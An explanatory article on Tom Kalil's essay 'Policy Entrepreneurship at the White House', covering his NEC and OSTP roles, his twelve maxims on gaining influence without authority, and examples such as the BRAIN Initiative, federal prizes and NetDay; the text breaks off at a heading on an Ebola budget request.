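# Tom Kalil's Essay "Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House"

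## The essay, its author and the job it describes

*Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House* (2017) is an essay by Tom Kalil, an American policy adviser, about how to get things done in a large organization when the people who must act do not work for you. Its subtitle, "Getting Things Done in Large Organizations", describes the contents better than its title does. Kalil spent 16 years on the White House staff, under Bill Clinton from 1993 to 2001 and under Barack Obama from 2009 to 2017. MIT Press published the essay in its journal *Innovations: Technology, Governance, Globalization* (volume 11, issue 3–4, pages 4 to 21).

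The essay is short, and a good part of it is autobiography. One reader, who works in digital education at the University of Bristol, counted six pages of career history followed by ten of advice, a rough count that falls two short of the journal's page range. The advice centers on twelve numbered rules, which Kalil calls maxims. The career history seems useful even to people who don't want to become policy advisers, though the Bristol reader thought it probably wasn't. Kalil drew the advice from two particular jobs, and some of it looks odd or obvious until one knows what the holder of those jobs could and could not do.

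### Two White House offices

Kalil described his career in Wiblin and Harris's *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (2019), an interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. He had studied political science and international economics rather than a natural science. In the summer of 1987 he volunteered on the issues staff of Michael Dukakis's presidential campaign. Dukakis lost, but several of the people Kalil had worked for on the campaign later worked for Clinton. They recommended him to Robert Rubin, the investment banker Clinton had chosen to run a new National Economic Council (NEC). Kalil joined the NEC in his late twenties and took charge of technology policy, on a staff that varied between 20 and 30 people.

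Kalil spent the Bush years at the University of California, Berkeley, and returned to the White House in 2009 as a deputy to John Holdren, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Holdren had never worked in government, and Kalil expected to mostly help him navigate it. Then Kalil asked if he could recruit people for projects that interested him, found he liked recruiting, and ended up with a team of about 20 at any one time. His work in his two White House jobs led to dozens of science and technology initiatives, in fields from nanotechnology to brain research.

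The NEC was new when Kalil joined it, and it could not command anyone. Clinton created it by executive order in 1993. *The National Economic Council*, a briefing paper by Bledsoe and Mayer for incoming White House staff, lists the four duties the order gave it: coordinating economic policy-making, advising the president, checking that decisions fit the president's goals, and monitoring how departments carry them out. The council's members include the president and most of the cabinet, and its staff do the preparatory work for them. Most former directors describe the main role as that of an "honest broker", who makes sure the president hears every department's case. When Rubin disagreed with a cabinet member, he often brought that person along to the briefing.

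The NEC got what power it had from Clinton, who sent people back to it when they tried to go around it. Bledsoe and Mayer say its influence depends on how much the president cares about economic questions and how far he trusts the director. Health care, for instance, has been on the council's agenda under some presidents but not others.

OSTP rests on firmer legal ground, since Congress established it by statute in 1976, but the statute mostly gives it things to advise on. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017), the director has no direct authority over federal agencies, nor over the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget proposal. The yearly budget process shows what this means in practice:

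1. OSTP and OMB ask the agencies for their research priorities and then issue a joint memorandum setting out the administration's.
2. The agencies draft their budgets. OSTP advises them as they do so, but does not review the finished proposals before they go to OMB.
3. OSTP helps OMB review the proposals, and comments while the agencies and OMB negotiate over money.
4. OSTP advises on the quality of what is left. The president, the OMB director and the cabinet make the final choices.

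An OSTP staffer who wants money for a research program has several chances to argue for it, but someone else makes the final decision.

The office is also small. Under Obama its yearly funding ranged from $4.5 million to $7.0 million, when OMB had about $89 million and 470 staff. Congress cut OSTP's appropriation by nearly a third for fiscal 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023). That report also describes the same four budget steps, still in place a decade later. From 1996 to 2013, OSTP paid between 23 and 33 people from its own funds. It also borrowed civil servants from their agencies, academics on temporary assignment, and fellows whose salaries often come from scientific societies or foundations. The number of borrowed staff rose from about 30 to about 70 over the Obama years, by the end of which they made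 up about two-thirds of the office. OSTP's own payroll had little room for Kalil's 20 people, so other organizations probably paid many of them.

### Influence without authority

Kalil calls working under these conditions "influence without authority", meaning getting people to act when they do not report to you and you do not control their budget. The Bristol reader singled out the essay's phrase "Influence without authority as a job description", which describes Kalil's job fairly literally. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had a desk, a phone, a computer and a White House business card. He had almost no staff, especially under Clinton. To act on an idea, he therefore had to build a coalition around it and win the agreement of people who "in no way reported to me".

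Kalil did not claim to have originated most of the ideas he promoted. In Clearer Thinking's *Becoming a policy entrepreneur* (2023), an interview with Spencer Greenberg, he described the job as talking to science agencies, university researchers, companies and investors, and looking for ideas that the president should know about and support "in some concrete way". A person in that position lacks the expertise and the money himself, but he knows people who have them and has some claim on the president's attention.

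"Without authority" accurately describes Kalil's place on the organization chart, but working at the White House gave him influence that came from the president. He could send the president a decision memo with a box to check, and he told Wiblin that many people will turn up to a meeting if someone who works for the president invites them. Somebody in the middle of a university or a charity who tries the same methods will have none of this influence, or much less of it.

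Greenberg raised roughly this objection, and Kalil conceded that not everyone can get a memo to the president. He replied that many decisions don't need to go that high, because Cabinet members and the officials just below them can make them. He added that congressional staff in their twenties can have real effect if they work for the right committee chair, and that a person who can't reach the decision-maker may know someone who can, or be two or three introductions away. This is plausible, but each intermediary is one more person to persuade, and Kalil's own record comes from a position where he needed very few.

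Wiblin asked whether having influence but no authority was mostly a handicap. Kalil thought it had one large advantage, since he could work on many more things. His division at OSTP was named technology and innovation, and the standing joke there was, "If it's not technology, it's innovation." If he had been responsible for one issue, with its own budget and staff, people would have looked at him strangely when he offered opinions on their issues.

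Wiblin suggested that having few subordinates also helped, because someone with many spends all day managing them and keeping existing programs going, and Kalil agreed. This applies better to Kalil's Clinton years than to his Obama years, when he had a team to manage. But the team let him put one person on an issue full time and pursue several issues in parallel, while the agencies still ran any resulting programs.

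### What a policy entrepreneur is

Kalil calls a person who does this work well a policy entrepreneur. The Living Library, an online digest of work on governance, reproduces the essay's opening paragraph in its entry *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House*. Kalil writes there that on a good day he and his colleagues managed to be policy entrepreneurs, meaning that they generated or spotted new ideas, worked out and compared the options, supported a sound process for choosing among them, made sure agencies carried out the decision, and monitored whether the president's policies were effective.

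The political scientist John Kingdon popularized the term "policy entrepreneur" in 1984, long before Kalil's essay, although he was not the first to use it, as Mintrom notes in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* (2019). Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs may work inside or outside government, in elected or appointed posts, interest groups or research organizations. Their defining characteristic is that they invest their own resources, "time, energy, reputation, and sometimes money", in the hope of a future return. They may champion one solution for years before an election, a budget cycle or a crisis gives them an opening.

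Kingdon compares the policy entrepreneur to an investor who puts something of their own at risk, while Kalil, in the Clearer Thinking interview, used the comparison of a founder who spots an unmet need and then has to learn how to raise money, hire people and find customers. The policy entrepreneur likewise spots something the government should start or stop doing and has to learn how to make that happen.

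Kingdon treats policy entrepreneurs as a distinct class of political actor, unlike the typical official, whereas Kalil's phrase "on a good day" describes policy entrepreneurship as something an official does some of the time. Kalil's definition also includes implementation and monitoring, while the investment Kingdon describes could end once the policy passes. The essay's reference to the president's policies reflects an insider's perspective. Kalil later said that outsiders can do the work too, but that they need at least one partner on the inside, a condition absent from Kingdon's definition.

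The difference that matters most for the evidence is how the two definitions treat failure. Kingdon would still count someone who pushed an idea for ten years without success as a policy entrepreneur, because they made the investment. In the 2023 interview, Kalil described the policy entrepreneur as someone capable of "actually getting something to happen in the world". That definition tends to exclude people who try and fail, which makes it hard to tell how often the method works.

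Kalil's own definition also contains some tension. It includes supporting a sound decision process, which is the duty of an honest broker who is supposed to be neutral about the result, but an entrepreneur wants a particular result. Bledsoe and Mayer quote the political scientist Chris Dolan, who argued that the first four NEC directors, including Rubin, used the council to maximize their own power over policy. Rubin thought he could argue for whatever he believed as long as everyone could see that he ran the process neutrally. A staffer in Kalil's position had a practical reason to do the same, because he needed the same departments for his next idea and they would remember a rigged meeting.

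### Tacit knowledge and the twelve maxims

Kalil wrote the essay because people who have done the job know things that they find hard to pass on. He calls this tacit knowledge and says it is "more like learning to ride a bicycle than memorizing the quadratic formula," a passage that Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists quotes in *Bring on the Policy Entrepreneurs* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024).

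His hiring fits the claim. He told Wiblin and Harris that White House jobs require qualities a résumé does not show, such as common sense and the ability to work without supervision, so people there rely heavily on former colleagues and on recommendations from people they trust.

But if the comparison with the bicycle is right, it is strange to offer a list of rules, because nobody learns to balance from a list. Anyone would agree, for example, with the advice to make it as easy as possible for other people to help you. Following it requires knowing what is easy and what is hard for a particular agency. Kalil calls this "fine grained institutional information", and a maxim can't supply it.

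Kalil's team at OSTP collected mottos on a whiteboard that belonged to his deputy, Kumar Garg, according to *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, an interview in Statecraft, a newsletter about how government works. The team did the job every day with Kalil there to coach them, so a motto could remind them of something they had already seen happen. Readers of the essay get rules like these without that experience or coaching. Kalil seems to have noticed this gap, since he later suggested that someone interview officials as they left government, while their memories were fresh. Statecraft grew out of that suggestion, and such interviews preserve details that a motto has to leave out.

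The maxims below are listed in Kalil's order. Their wording follows two articles by the Helen Brown Group, a consultancy for fundraising researchers, one covering the first six maxims and the other the last six. The first and ninth are slightly reworded here. The next two sections discuss the maxims in the order the work happens, from settling on an idea to seeing it carried out.

1. Have an agenda, rather than merely reacting to other people's agendas or to outside events.
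2. Ask interesting questions.
3. If you want someone to help you, make it as easy as possible.
4. Work from the top down and the bottom up.
5. Understand the pros and cons of multilateralism, minilateralism, and bilateralism.
6. Increase the likelihood of follow up.
7. Find and recruit allies.
8. Think of the end at the beginning.
9. Save the world one document at a time, also put as "write it down, make it happen".
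10. Make the schedule your friend.
11. Use standing meetings effectively.
12. Have a large and constantly growing "toolbox."

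## Defining the idea, who must act and with what tools

### Fifteen minutes with the President

Kalil used to pose a thought experiment to people who wanted the government to do something. You have 15 minutes with the President in the Oval Office, and he offers to call anyone on the planet, or several people at once, if you give him a good idea. He can give orders to people who work for him, such as the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and he can challenge anyone else, such as the president of a university. Whom should he call, and what should he ask them to do?

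Kalil came up with this because of a conversation he kept having at the White House, which he described to Clearer Thinking. A visitor would tell him that the thing they worked on was very important. Kalil would grant that for the sake of the meeting and ask what they wanted him to do. The visitor would say that he should make it a priority. When he asked what that would look like, the visitor often couldn't say, having prepared a case for the subject's importance but no specific request.

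A good answer to the question of who must act names particular people or organizations, who may be outside the government. Low-carbon steel is one of Kalil's examples. The US government doesn't buy much steel, but car makers do, so a president who wants a market for low-carbon steel should probably call them.

In the University of Bristol reader's summary, the follow-up questions are whether the people being called would be willing and able to act, whether anything could make them more so, and which existing forums could be used to advance the idea. Kalil told Wiblin and Harris that companies will not act against their shareholders' interests just because a president asks, and that getting them to do so requires passing a law. But he also described employers who kept poaching technical workers from one another. The White House suggested that they work with training providers to train more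 of these workers, and the employers liked the idea because each of them was short of staff.

An agency may like an idea but have nobody who can run it. Borrowing an expert might help in that case, but more enthusiasm won't.

The Bristol reader tried the exercise with the university's vice-chancellor in place of the President, found it empowering, and admitted to not having an answer yet. A plan needs more than a phone call, though, and the maxims on preparation cover some of the rest.

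### An agenda, and questions for other people

Having an agenda (maxim 1) takes some effort at the White House, because so much work arrives whether or not staff have one. They have to respond to a crisis such as Ebola. Reporters check whether the president has kept his campaign promises. Companies bring their own problems. Apple, for instance, warned Kalil's office that an export law was about to classify one of its computers as a supercomputer. Kalil thought he was lucky to work on technology because, unlike colleagues who dealt with Bosnia, he could occasionally stop and ask what to do next.

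Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship*, a guide from the organization that Kalil now runs, has a list of questions that someone with an agenda should be able to answer. In shortened form:

- What is the situation now, and what would a better one look like?
- What would public and private organizations have to do, and with what resources?
- Why would doing A cause B?
- How will you know if it worked, and what can you measure along the way?
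- Whom do you have to convince, and who will carry it out?
- How would you explain it to someone who isn't an expert?

The Bristol reader thought the key question was why you believe the idea is right and will work. It is probably also the question an enthusiast is most likely to skip, and knowing whom to call doesn't show that the idea is good.

Kalil preferred to hire people who had the beginnings of an agenda. Maya Shankar, who was finishing postdoctoral work in neuroscience, wanted the US to have something like Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, which applies research on human behavior to government programs. She started with no budget, recruited 20 behavioral scientists and got them working with agencies on 60 projects. Obama then signed an executive order that formally established the US team.

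Much of Kalil's own agenda came from asking people questions (maxim 2). The Helen Brown Group's *Leading from Behind Part 1* distinguishes questions that help others notice something from questions that show off the asker's knowledge. Kalil mostly used questions to find ideas and then check them. According to *From Moonshots to Stagnation*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School (HKS) Student Policy Review, he constantly asked people at the White House what the modern equivalent of Kennedy's Moon landing would be.

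When someone had an answer, Kalil took it to other experts. He gave more weight to researchers who had delivered before without overhyping their work, and he tried not to rely on one charismatic person. If good scientists disagreed about the best approach, he wanted to know why. He didn't always need to settle the disagreement, because a government can fund both approaches, while a researcher has to stake a career on one.

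### Starting from the end

Thinking of the end at the beginning (maxim 8) mostly guards against work that leads nowhere. Kalil gave Statecraft the example of a new arrival at OSTP who wants science to help with some problem and decides to write a report on the gaps in federal research. The staffer organizes workshops, drafts the report, gets the agencies to clear it and posts it online. No agency has agreed to fund anything at that point, and Kalil called this mistaking activity for progress.

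Kalil didn't object to research agendas, but he wanted his staff to know before they started one what would happen after it was published. To fill the gaps, somebody at an agency or at OMB has to change a budget, so it would make sense to ask that person early what they would need to see. The Bristol reader's list of the essay's warnings also includes spending too much time on reports.

### Finding the document and its owner

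Government decisions usually take the form of documents, which is why Kalil advises people to "save the world one document at a time" (maxim 9). He compares officials to a priest, who changes a couple's legal status by pronouncing them married. Similarly, an executive order may have been a Word file on Kalil's computer the week before, but once the president signs it, cabinet members have instructions to follow.

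Some documents frame a decision and get someone to make it. A decision memo, for example, gives the president the background, the options and the arguments for and against each. Others, such as a regulation or a call for research proposals, carry the decision out. Someone whose memo is approved still has to think through the regulation or other document needed to put the decision into effect.

The next step is to find out who is drafting the document, or, as Kalil's team put it, "who owns the paper". When people asked Kalil how he had gotten a line into the State of the Union address, he said he had talked to the speechwriter, and they were disappointed that the answer was so simple. But he admitted to Statecraft that the hard part was building a relationship with the speechwriter, which most people have no chance to do. For money, the owner is often OMB. It is best to own the document yourself,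 and offering to draft one for somebody else can also be a favor to them.

Kalil's later explanations of this maxim are about documents that commit an organization to something. In a charity, the nearest equivalent might be a board paper or a line in next year's budget. Readers outside government can easily take the maxim more broadly, as general advice to write things down. The Helen Brown Group did so, and recommended manuals, user guides and fact sheets, which are also useful.

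### Choosing the tool

A large toolbox (maxim 12) keeps you from using the same policy instrument for every problem. Kalil told Clearer Thinking that he focused on five tools: legislation, the president's budget, executive action under existing law, the president's ability to bring people together, and recruitment. The table divides these slightly further and adds the documents they require, most of them from Renaissance Philanthropy's guide.

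| Goal | Instrument | Document | Kalil's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give agencies a power they lack | Legislation | Text of a bill | Prizes at every agency |
| Pay for a large research program | Budget | Proposal for the president's budget, then an appropriation | Nanotechnology |
| Use a power that an agency already has | Regulation | Draft rule for public comment, then a final rule | Entry for immigrant entrepreneurs |
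| Show agencies that the president wants something done | Executive order | The signed order | Behavioral science team |
| Get companies, schools and foundations to act | White House event | Written commitments | Computer science in high schools |
| Reward a result without choosing the team | Incentive prize | Prize rules | Self-driving car competitions |
| Bring in missing skills | Recruitment | Job descriptions | US Digital Service |

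The obvious tool is sometimes unavailable. When it became clear that Congress would not pass an immigration law, a member of Kalil's team worked with the Department of Homeland Security on a rule for foreign entrepreneurs instead. But a later administration can undo a rule by issuing another one. A presidential order would not have worked for computer science classes, because the US has some 15,000 school districts and no minister who sets a national curriculum.

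Tools that look alike can also suit quite different problems. A prize needs a clearly defined goal. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately funded rocket that could carry the equivalent of three people to a height of 100 kilometers twice within two weeks, and a goal that specific leaves almost nothing to judge. Prizes are a poor fit for open-ended research, where nobody can define success in advance, and for new companies that can't afford to wait for the money.

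For that situation Kalil likes milestone payments, in which the government pays for each step toward the goal. NASA paid SpaceX this way to develop a rocket for the International Space Station. Kalil says NASA spent about $400 million on what would have cost $2 billion to $4 billion by its usual methods.

Nobody can master all of these tools. In a later blog post, *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*, Kalil suggests aiming only to know that a tool exists, roughly when to use it, and how to learn more.

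### A new program at DARPA or at the National Science Foundation

Knowing the tools helps little without knowing the organization that will use them. Suppose you want a new research program on defenses against engineered pathogens, an example Kalil used with Wiblin and Harris, at an illustrative cost of $20 million a year. You might try DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic science, mostly at universities.

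In 2019 Kalil said that DARPA had a budget of $3.5 billion and stopped each line of work after about four years, so a quarter of the money, or $875 million, became available for new projects every year. DARPA reports a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026 and a request for $5.039 billion for 2027. By Kalil's rule, about $1.08 billion would become available in 2026, and your program would need less than 2% of it. The rule is rough because it assumes that all projects last four years and end at an even rate, but there would be room for your program even if only an eighth of the budget became available.

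NSF funds whole fields indefinitely, and it won't stop supporting condensed matter physics to free up $20 million for your idea. You usually need new money, so you have to persuade NSF, OMB and finally Congress. This is also a bad time to ask. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* compares five agencies' regular appropriations for fiscal 2026, and only the Defense Department and NIH received more research money than the year before.

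Not everything at the Pentagon resembles DARPA. The administration's 2027 request would raise DARPA's budget by about $717 million. But it would cut the Pentagon's basic research funding by $207 million, and the Army's share of that funding by about a quarter, according to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026).

DARPA's director, whom an outsider would probably ask for a new program, doesn't necessarily choose what the agency works on next. DARPA hires program managers who bring their own ideas. Candidates give a job talk about the program they want to run and must answer the Heilmeier Catechism, a former director's list of questions for judging a research proposal. Kalil told Statecraft that a director who hears a good idea will probably ask whether anyone at DARPA could pitch and run it.

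So you would look for a first-rate scientist who has a good idea about pathogens and is willing to spend four years in Washington. If the President offered to make a call, you would have him ask her to apply for the job.

### Nanotechnology, the brain and prizes

Kalil's account of the National Nanotechnology Initiative is partly about translating science for politicians. In the late 1990s he asked researchers what might happen if the government made nanoscale science a priority. They talked about gigapascals and storing 10<sup>15</sup> bits in a cubic centimeter. He turned their answers into goals that a politician could repeat: detecting tumors before the eye can see them, storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and making materials stronger than steel at a fraction of the weight. Clinton announced the initiative in a speech at Caltech, committed to doubling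 federal funding, and warned that some of the goals might take 20 years.

Plain language was probably only one of the reasons this worked. Hardly anyone in the government outside the science agencies had heard of the field, so nobody opposed it. Kalil also had a reputation to draw on, because in 1993 he had shown White House colleagues the early web over a fast connection and told them it would be important. Someone with the same three goals but without that record might have failed.

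Kalil put the total investment at $23 billion in April 2019 and $38 billion in February 2023. These totals imply spending of nearly $4 billion a year between the two interviews, compared with an average of little more than $1 billion a year before, so the 2019 figure was probably out of date. Both figures measure government spending. For results, Kalil points to the lipid nanoparticles in the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19.

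Kalil checked the idea behind the BRAIN Initiative before it had a slogan. In late 2011 and 2012, scientists suggested to him that neuroscience should have its own Human Genome Project. He asked many other people whether imaging and materials had advanced far enough, and how much it would matter if the project succeeded. He learned that neuroscientists were short of tools. They could measure a few neurons precisely or take a fuzzy picture of the whole brain, but they couldn't measure anything in between. The government therefore funded better instruments rather than a particular theory of how the brain works.

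The proposal was still too technical to attract a broad coalition. Kalil's team and Obama's speechwriters reduced it to "Mapping the human brain", and Obama announced the project in his 2013 State of the Union address. The HKS Student Policy Review article, which draws on an interview with Kalil, says the project's momentum began with that phrase. The phrase is catchy but not very accurate, because people expect a map to be finished one day, whereas the scientists wanted something closer to a better microscope. Kalil warns that ambitious goals can lead people to overpromise.

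The initiative began as a $300 million public-private effort. According to Getting Smart's *Driving Innovation from the White House* (2015), Kalil said the effort could guide more than $4 billion of investment over 12 years. Congress later gave NIH's part of it ten years of dedicated funding in the 21st Century Cures Act. Kalil says Congress almost never does this. The dedicated funding ended with fiscal 2026, so NIH's part now depends on the ordinary yearly budget.

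Getting federal agencies the authority to offer prizes took two administrations. Under Clinton, Kalil helped DARPA get permission to offer prizes, which it used for self-driving car competitions. A team won on DARPA's second try. Under Obama, he worked with the Senate on a law that let every agency offer prizes of up to $50 million. He wanted a law because a new president who disliked prizes could easily repeal an executive order.

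He then looked for someone to lead a network of officials who would learn to run prizes, since an agency may ignore a power that nobody there knows how to use. By his count, agencies had used prizes more than 800 times by April 2019 and well over 1,000 times by February 2023, so the practice continued under presidents of both parties. These figures count competitions, so they don't show how many of the underlying problems were solved.

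### Evidence, past failures and the capacity to carry it out

Kalil picked those three cases as successes. When Wiblin asked about failures, Kalil mentioned the government's attempt to bring the US back into flat-panel displays after Korea and Japan had come to dominate the market. The government invested some money, and he doesn't think much came of it. The people behind that plan could have answered the 15-minute question, since they knew whom to call and what to ask for, but they had too little reason to think the plan would work.

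His later exercises deal with this more directly. In one, you imagine a magic laptop that makes any press release you write on it come true. You write a headline that states the goal, several paragraphs of context, and a paragraph or two on each participant, in the form "organization A takes action B to achieve goal C". Each organization must plausibly be willing and able to take its action. The format is useful because you must write down the supposed link between B and C, so other people can question it.

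Kalil then asks what evidence supports that link and what the risks are. He concedes that people who are used to getting things done may push a solution without good reason to believe in it. To reduce this risk, he suggests funding ideas in stages, with modest sums for new ideas, medium-sized grants to evaluate the promising ones, and large grants only for those that have passed a rigorous evaluation.

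In July 2024 Kalil published twelve questions for judging how ready a policy idea is, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Increasing the “Policy Readiness” of Ideas*. He modeled them on the scale that NASA and the Defense Department use to rate how mature a technology is. Some repeat the agenda questions and others are new. If officials have worked on a problem for decades without much success, he asks whether there is a new idea worth trying or an important change in circumstances. That question would have been hard to answer for the display plan. He also asks what other countries have tried, why reasonable people might disagree, and what happens once a measure becomes a target. For example, a police chief under pressure to reduce violent crime might simply reclassify some of the crimes.

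Another question is whether the agencies involved can carry out the policy. Kalil told Clearer Thinking that policymakers don't think about this enough, because they tend to come from law, economics, campaigns, Congress and think tanks, and few have run an operation. The longer he stayed in government, the more he asked whether anyone there could do what the president was about to approve. If nobody could, he thought he should either drop the idea or make sure the government recruited people who could.

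The comparison with NASA's scale is somewhat generous, because that scale has nine defined levels and Kalil's questions have no levels or scores. Two people who disagreed about how ready an idea is would have no way to settle it. Kalil also gives no data on whether ideas that do well on the questions are more likely to succeed.

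## Getting other people to act and follow through

### Choosing allies

Once you know who must act and which document they must sign, getting them to do it usually starts with finding allies (maxim 7). In the Helen Brown Group's summary, Kalil recommends people with ideas, powerful people's assistants and chiefs of staff, people who have a lot of social capital or want to advance their careers, and "doers", who follow up when they say they will. Renaissance Philanthropy's guide adds schedulers, journalists, foundation staff, and organizations that can bring in many members at once.

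The list includes assistants because an official with a full calendar may never see a request that her scheduler turns away. Doers are harder to spot, because almost everyone sounds willing in a meeting. The guide describes them as people who take responsibility for carrying out an idea, even when parts of it fall outside their job, and who will explain where they are stuck and what help they need. If everyone supports you but you are still doing all the work, you don't have any doers yet. Giving people a small task early on is probably the easiest way to identify them.

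Brown would add people who will tell you that the plan is bad. The flat-panel display effort could have used a few of them.

Kalil often let his allies have the credit. He told Wiblin and Harris that some agencies badly wanted their own official to introduce the President, and Kalil's team was happy to let them. Doug Rand, a member of the team, described them as dolphins, not sharks. Giving credit away did little harm to Kalil's career, because the few people whose opinion mattered to it knew what he had done. He conceded that an academic who promoted other people's ideas would have trouble getting ahead.

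### Everyone together, a small group or one at a time

Maxim 5 takes its terms from diplomacy, where multilateralism means working with everyone at once, bilateralism with one partner, and minilateralism with a small group. The political economist Miles Kahler coined "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), and the journalist Moisés Naím later popularized it. Brown reads the maxim as advice about networking, from speaking at a conference to having lunch with one colleague. For someone building a coalition, it also applies to deciding whom to approach together.

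Approaching everyone together makes sense when each party's contribution would achieve little alone. People used to tell Kalil they felt like they were fighting a forest fire with an eyedropper. They found their part more meaningful when they could see what the federal government, the states, foundations and companies would each do. Similarly, a campaign volunteer will knock on a hundred doors because other volunteers are doing the same. The employers who kept poaching each other's technical workers had a similar problem, since a company that trains workers on its own may lose them to a neighboring company.

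Large groups move slowly and bargain among themselves. In the 1990s Kalil worked on the bill that became the 1996 Telecommunications Act, while different parts of the industry fought over it. He told Clearer Thinking that the need for a deal they could all accept left fewer options to consider. Federal agencies can also be hard to bring together. FAS's *Why Interagency Policy Coordination Efforts Frequently Fail (And How To Fix Them)* partly blames "tribalism" in how agencies run their programs.

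Kalil needed only one partner for his work on hazardous asteroids. He had read about them and found that NASA was spending little on the problem. Lori Garver, the agency's deputy administrator, shared his interest and called the goal "being smarter than the dinosaurs". The work already fit NASA's mission, so there was little reason to bring in a dozen other agencies.

A small group works when a few members hold most of what you need. One of Kalil's favorite examples of a well-designed incentive also shows this. Five countries and the Gates Foundation promised GSK and Pfizer that if the companies developed a safe and effective vaccine for poor countries, they would buy millions of doses at a set price. The six buyers had enough money to create a market without waiting for other governments to join.

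Kalil asks the same questions about each member of a group, whatever its size: why acting is in their interest, who is the best person to ask them, and, if they are willing but unable, whether another member can remove the obstacle. A coalition is in trouble if its members all endorse the goal but can't name the step they will take.

### Leaders and staff at once

Working from the top down and the bottom up (maxim 4) means getting both the person in charge and the people who will do the work to agree. The leader can approve the plan and fund it. The staff know what is feasible and whether somebody has tried it before, and many will still be there after the leader leaves.

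Obama's support was not always enough. Kalil said the President was more excited about science and mathematics education than the Department of Education was, and the department's response reflected that. White House staff can threaten an agency's budget or take a dispute to a higher level, but MITRE (2021), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, advises them to do this as little as possible. Experienced agency representatives know that such threats are rare and use this to their agency's benefit. They also recognize political promises that nobody is likely to keep.

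Enthusiastic staff with no senior backer have the opposite problem, because they can't commit the agency to anything.

Some agencies make it hard to work from the bottom up. Dean Ball, who left OSTP in 2025, writes in *What It's Like to Work at the White House* (2025) that the most difficult agencies centralize their contact with the White House, so a staffer there hears only what the agency's top offices pass on. Assurances from those offices that everything is going well are weak evidence. If the staffer can reach someone lower down, a better check is to ask what that person is doing about the project this week.

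### Making the request easy

People already have more to do than they have time for, so they rarely welcome another task. Kalil describes the wrong way to ask as moving a monkey from your own back to somebody else's. When he wanted a cabinet member's support, he asked whether Holdren would look at an email if Kalil drafted it, and send it if he was comfortable with the content, rather than asking Holdren to work out how to get that support. Holdren generally agreed, and according to Statecraft he would add something personal that Kalil couldn't, such as a line about the last time he and the recipient had dinner.

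He treated agencies in a similar way. If he wanted one to work on an initiative, he asked for less each time it said no:

1. Do you have an expert who could work on this with us?
2. Do you have the budget to hire one?
3. Would you provide a desk and a phone if we found you an expert at no cost?

Each question removes one reason to refuse. The last request is so small that an agency that turns it down probably doesn't want the project, and it is better to learn that early.

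Kalil recruited a number of his own staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow people for up to four years from universities, state and local governments, and some nonprofits, but not from companies. A borrowed expert is free to the agency, but someone else has to pay the salary. Kalil thought that few officials knew about the law and that many assumed they would have to run an open competition and take whoever won.

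If you have done most of the work for someone and they still don't act, you have probably misjudged what was stopping them. For example, you may have drafted an email for them when the obstacle was that their lawyers objected to the plan.

### Preparing the meeting

Brown lists four questions that Kalil asks about standing meetings (maxim 11), the regular ones that are on the calendar whether or not there is anything to decide:

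- What are you trying to accomplish?
- Have you "pre-sold" your position to the key participants?
- Should you bring a document to shape the discussion?
- Will clear next steps and assignments come out of it, and will the minutes record them?

Pre-selling means talking to the important participants beforehand. They can raise objections in private, where their minds are easier to change, and you can fix the proposal before others see it. A document helps because people tend to discuss whatever is in front of them.

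Kumar Garg, Kalil's former deputy, has discussed a distinction between "we care" meetings and "we decide" meetings, which the episode notes for *Doing Big Things in Policy* link to the former Treasury secretary Tim Geithner. A standing "we decide" meeting can easily become a "we care" meeting. This has happened if the same item comes back every month and nobody's assignment has changed. Kalil agreed with Wiblin that some government committees never resolve the issues sent to them, and that people learn from experience which ones these are.

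### Setting a date

Making the schedule your friend (maxim 10) was easier at the White House than in most places. If the President was holding an event on the BRAIN Initiative in two weeks, Kalil's staff could tell everyone that their part had to be ready because it was for the President.

Kalil's team also used events to collect commitments, which are specific actions that organizations publicly agree to take. Obama had said that students who win a science fair or robotics competition should get to visit the White House, as Super Bowl winners do. The resulting event gave the students some prestige and gave the team a deadline. In the time before it, the team asked organizations around the country what they were prepared to do for science education. To be part of the President's announcement, organizations that might otherwise have delayed for years had to decide by the day of the event.

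Wiblin was skeptical of such promises because a company might simply do what it had already planned. Kalil thought companies were more willing to act when they were part of a larger effort, as long as acting didn't hurt their shareholders. His view is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many of the commitments were new. A promise to do more of something is less convincing when it gives no amount or date.

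Renaissance Philanthropy also advises working backward from other useful annual dates, such as the State of the Union address, the president's budget and the defense bill. People without such a calendar can invent a deadline. Brown recommends this even for tasks you set yourself, though she thinks anyone should feel free to ask whether a date can move. An invented deadline stops working once people learn that nothing happens when they miss it.

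### NetDay

Kalil's best story about a deadline involves one he didn't set. In the mid-1990s Vice President Gore wanted to connect every American classroom to the internet. John Gage, of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had an idea for NetDay, a single day when tens of thousands of engineers would turn up at California schools and start wiring them. He made a web page showing what this would look like and emailed it to Kalil, who gave it to Gore.

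Gore thought that Sun, Apple, IBM and other companies had agreed to wire thousands of classrooms. He told Clinton so at their weekly lunch, and Clinton wanted to announce it. Kalil and Gage had about a week to call in every favor they had and get chief executives to appear in support of a plan that, by Kalil's account, the executives understood only vaguely.

The announcement came before people had signed up to volunteer. Gage built a website with a map of California's 12,000 public and private schools, each colored red, yellow or green according to how many volunteers it had. Volunteers could describe themselves as anything from an experienced network engineer to someone who would bring coffee and donuts. The organizers could see which communities were falling behind and encourage them. Clinton and Gore had promised to come back and take part, and by the time they did, tens of thousands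 of people had volunteered. Other states and some countries later held their own NetDays.

Kalil calls this a positive self-fulfilling prophecy. The map was probably as important as the announcement, because it divided one enormous job into 12,000 that a community could manage, and showed where nobody was doing them. The story also shows the risk of this approach. The President came close to announcing something that existed only on a web page, and Kalil remembers the period as nerve-wracking. He describes the turnout but doesn't say how many classrooms had a working connection afterward.

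### The Ebola budget request

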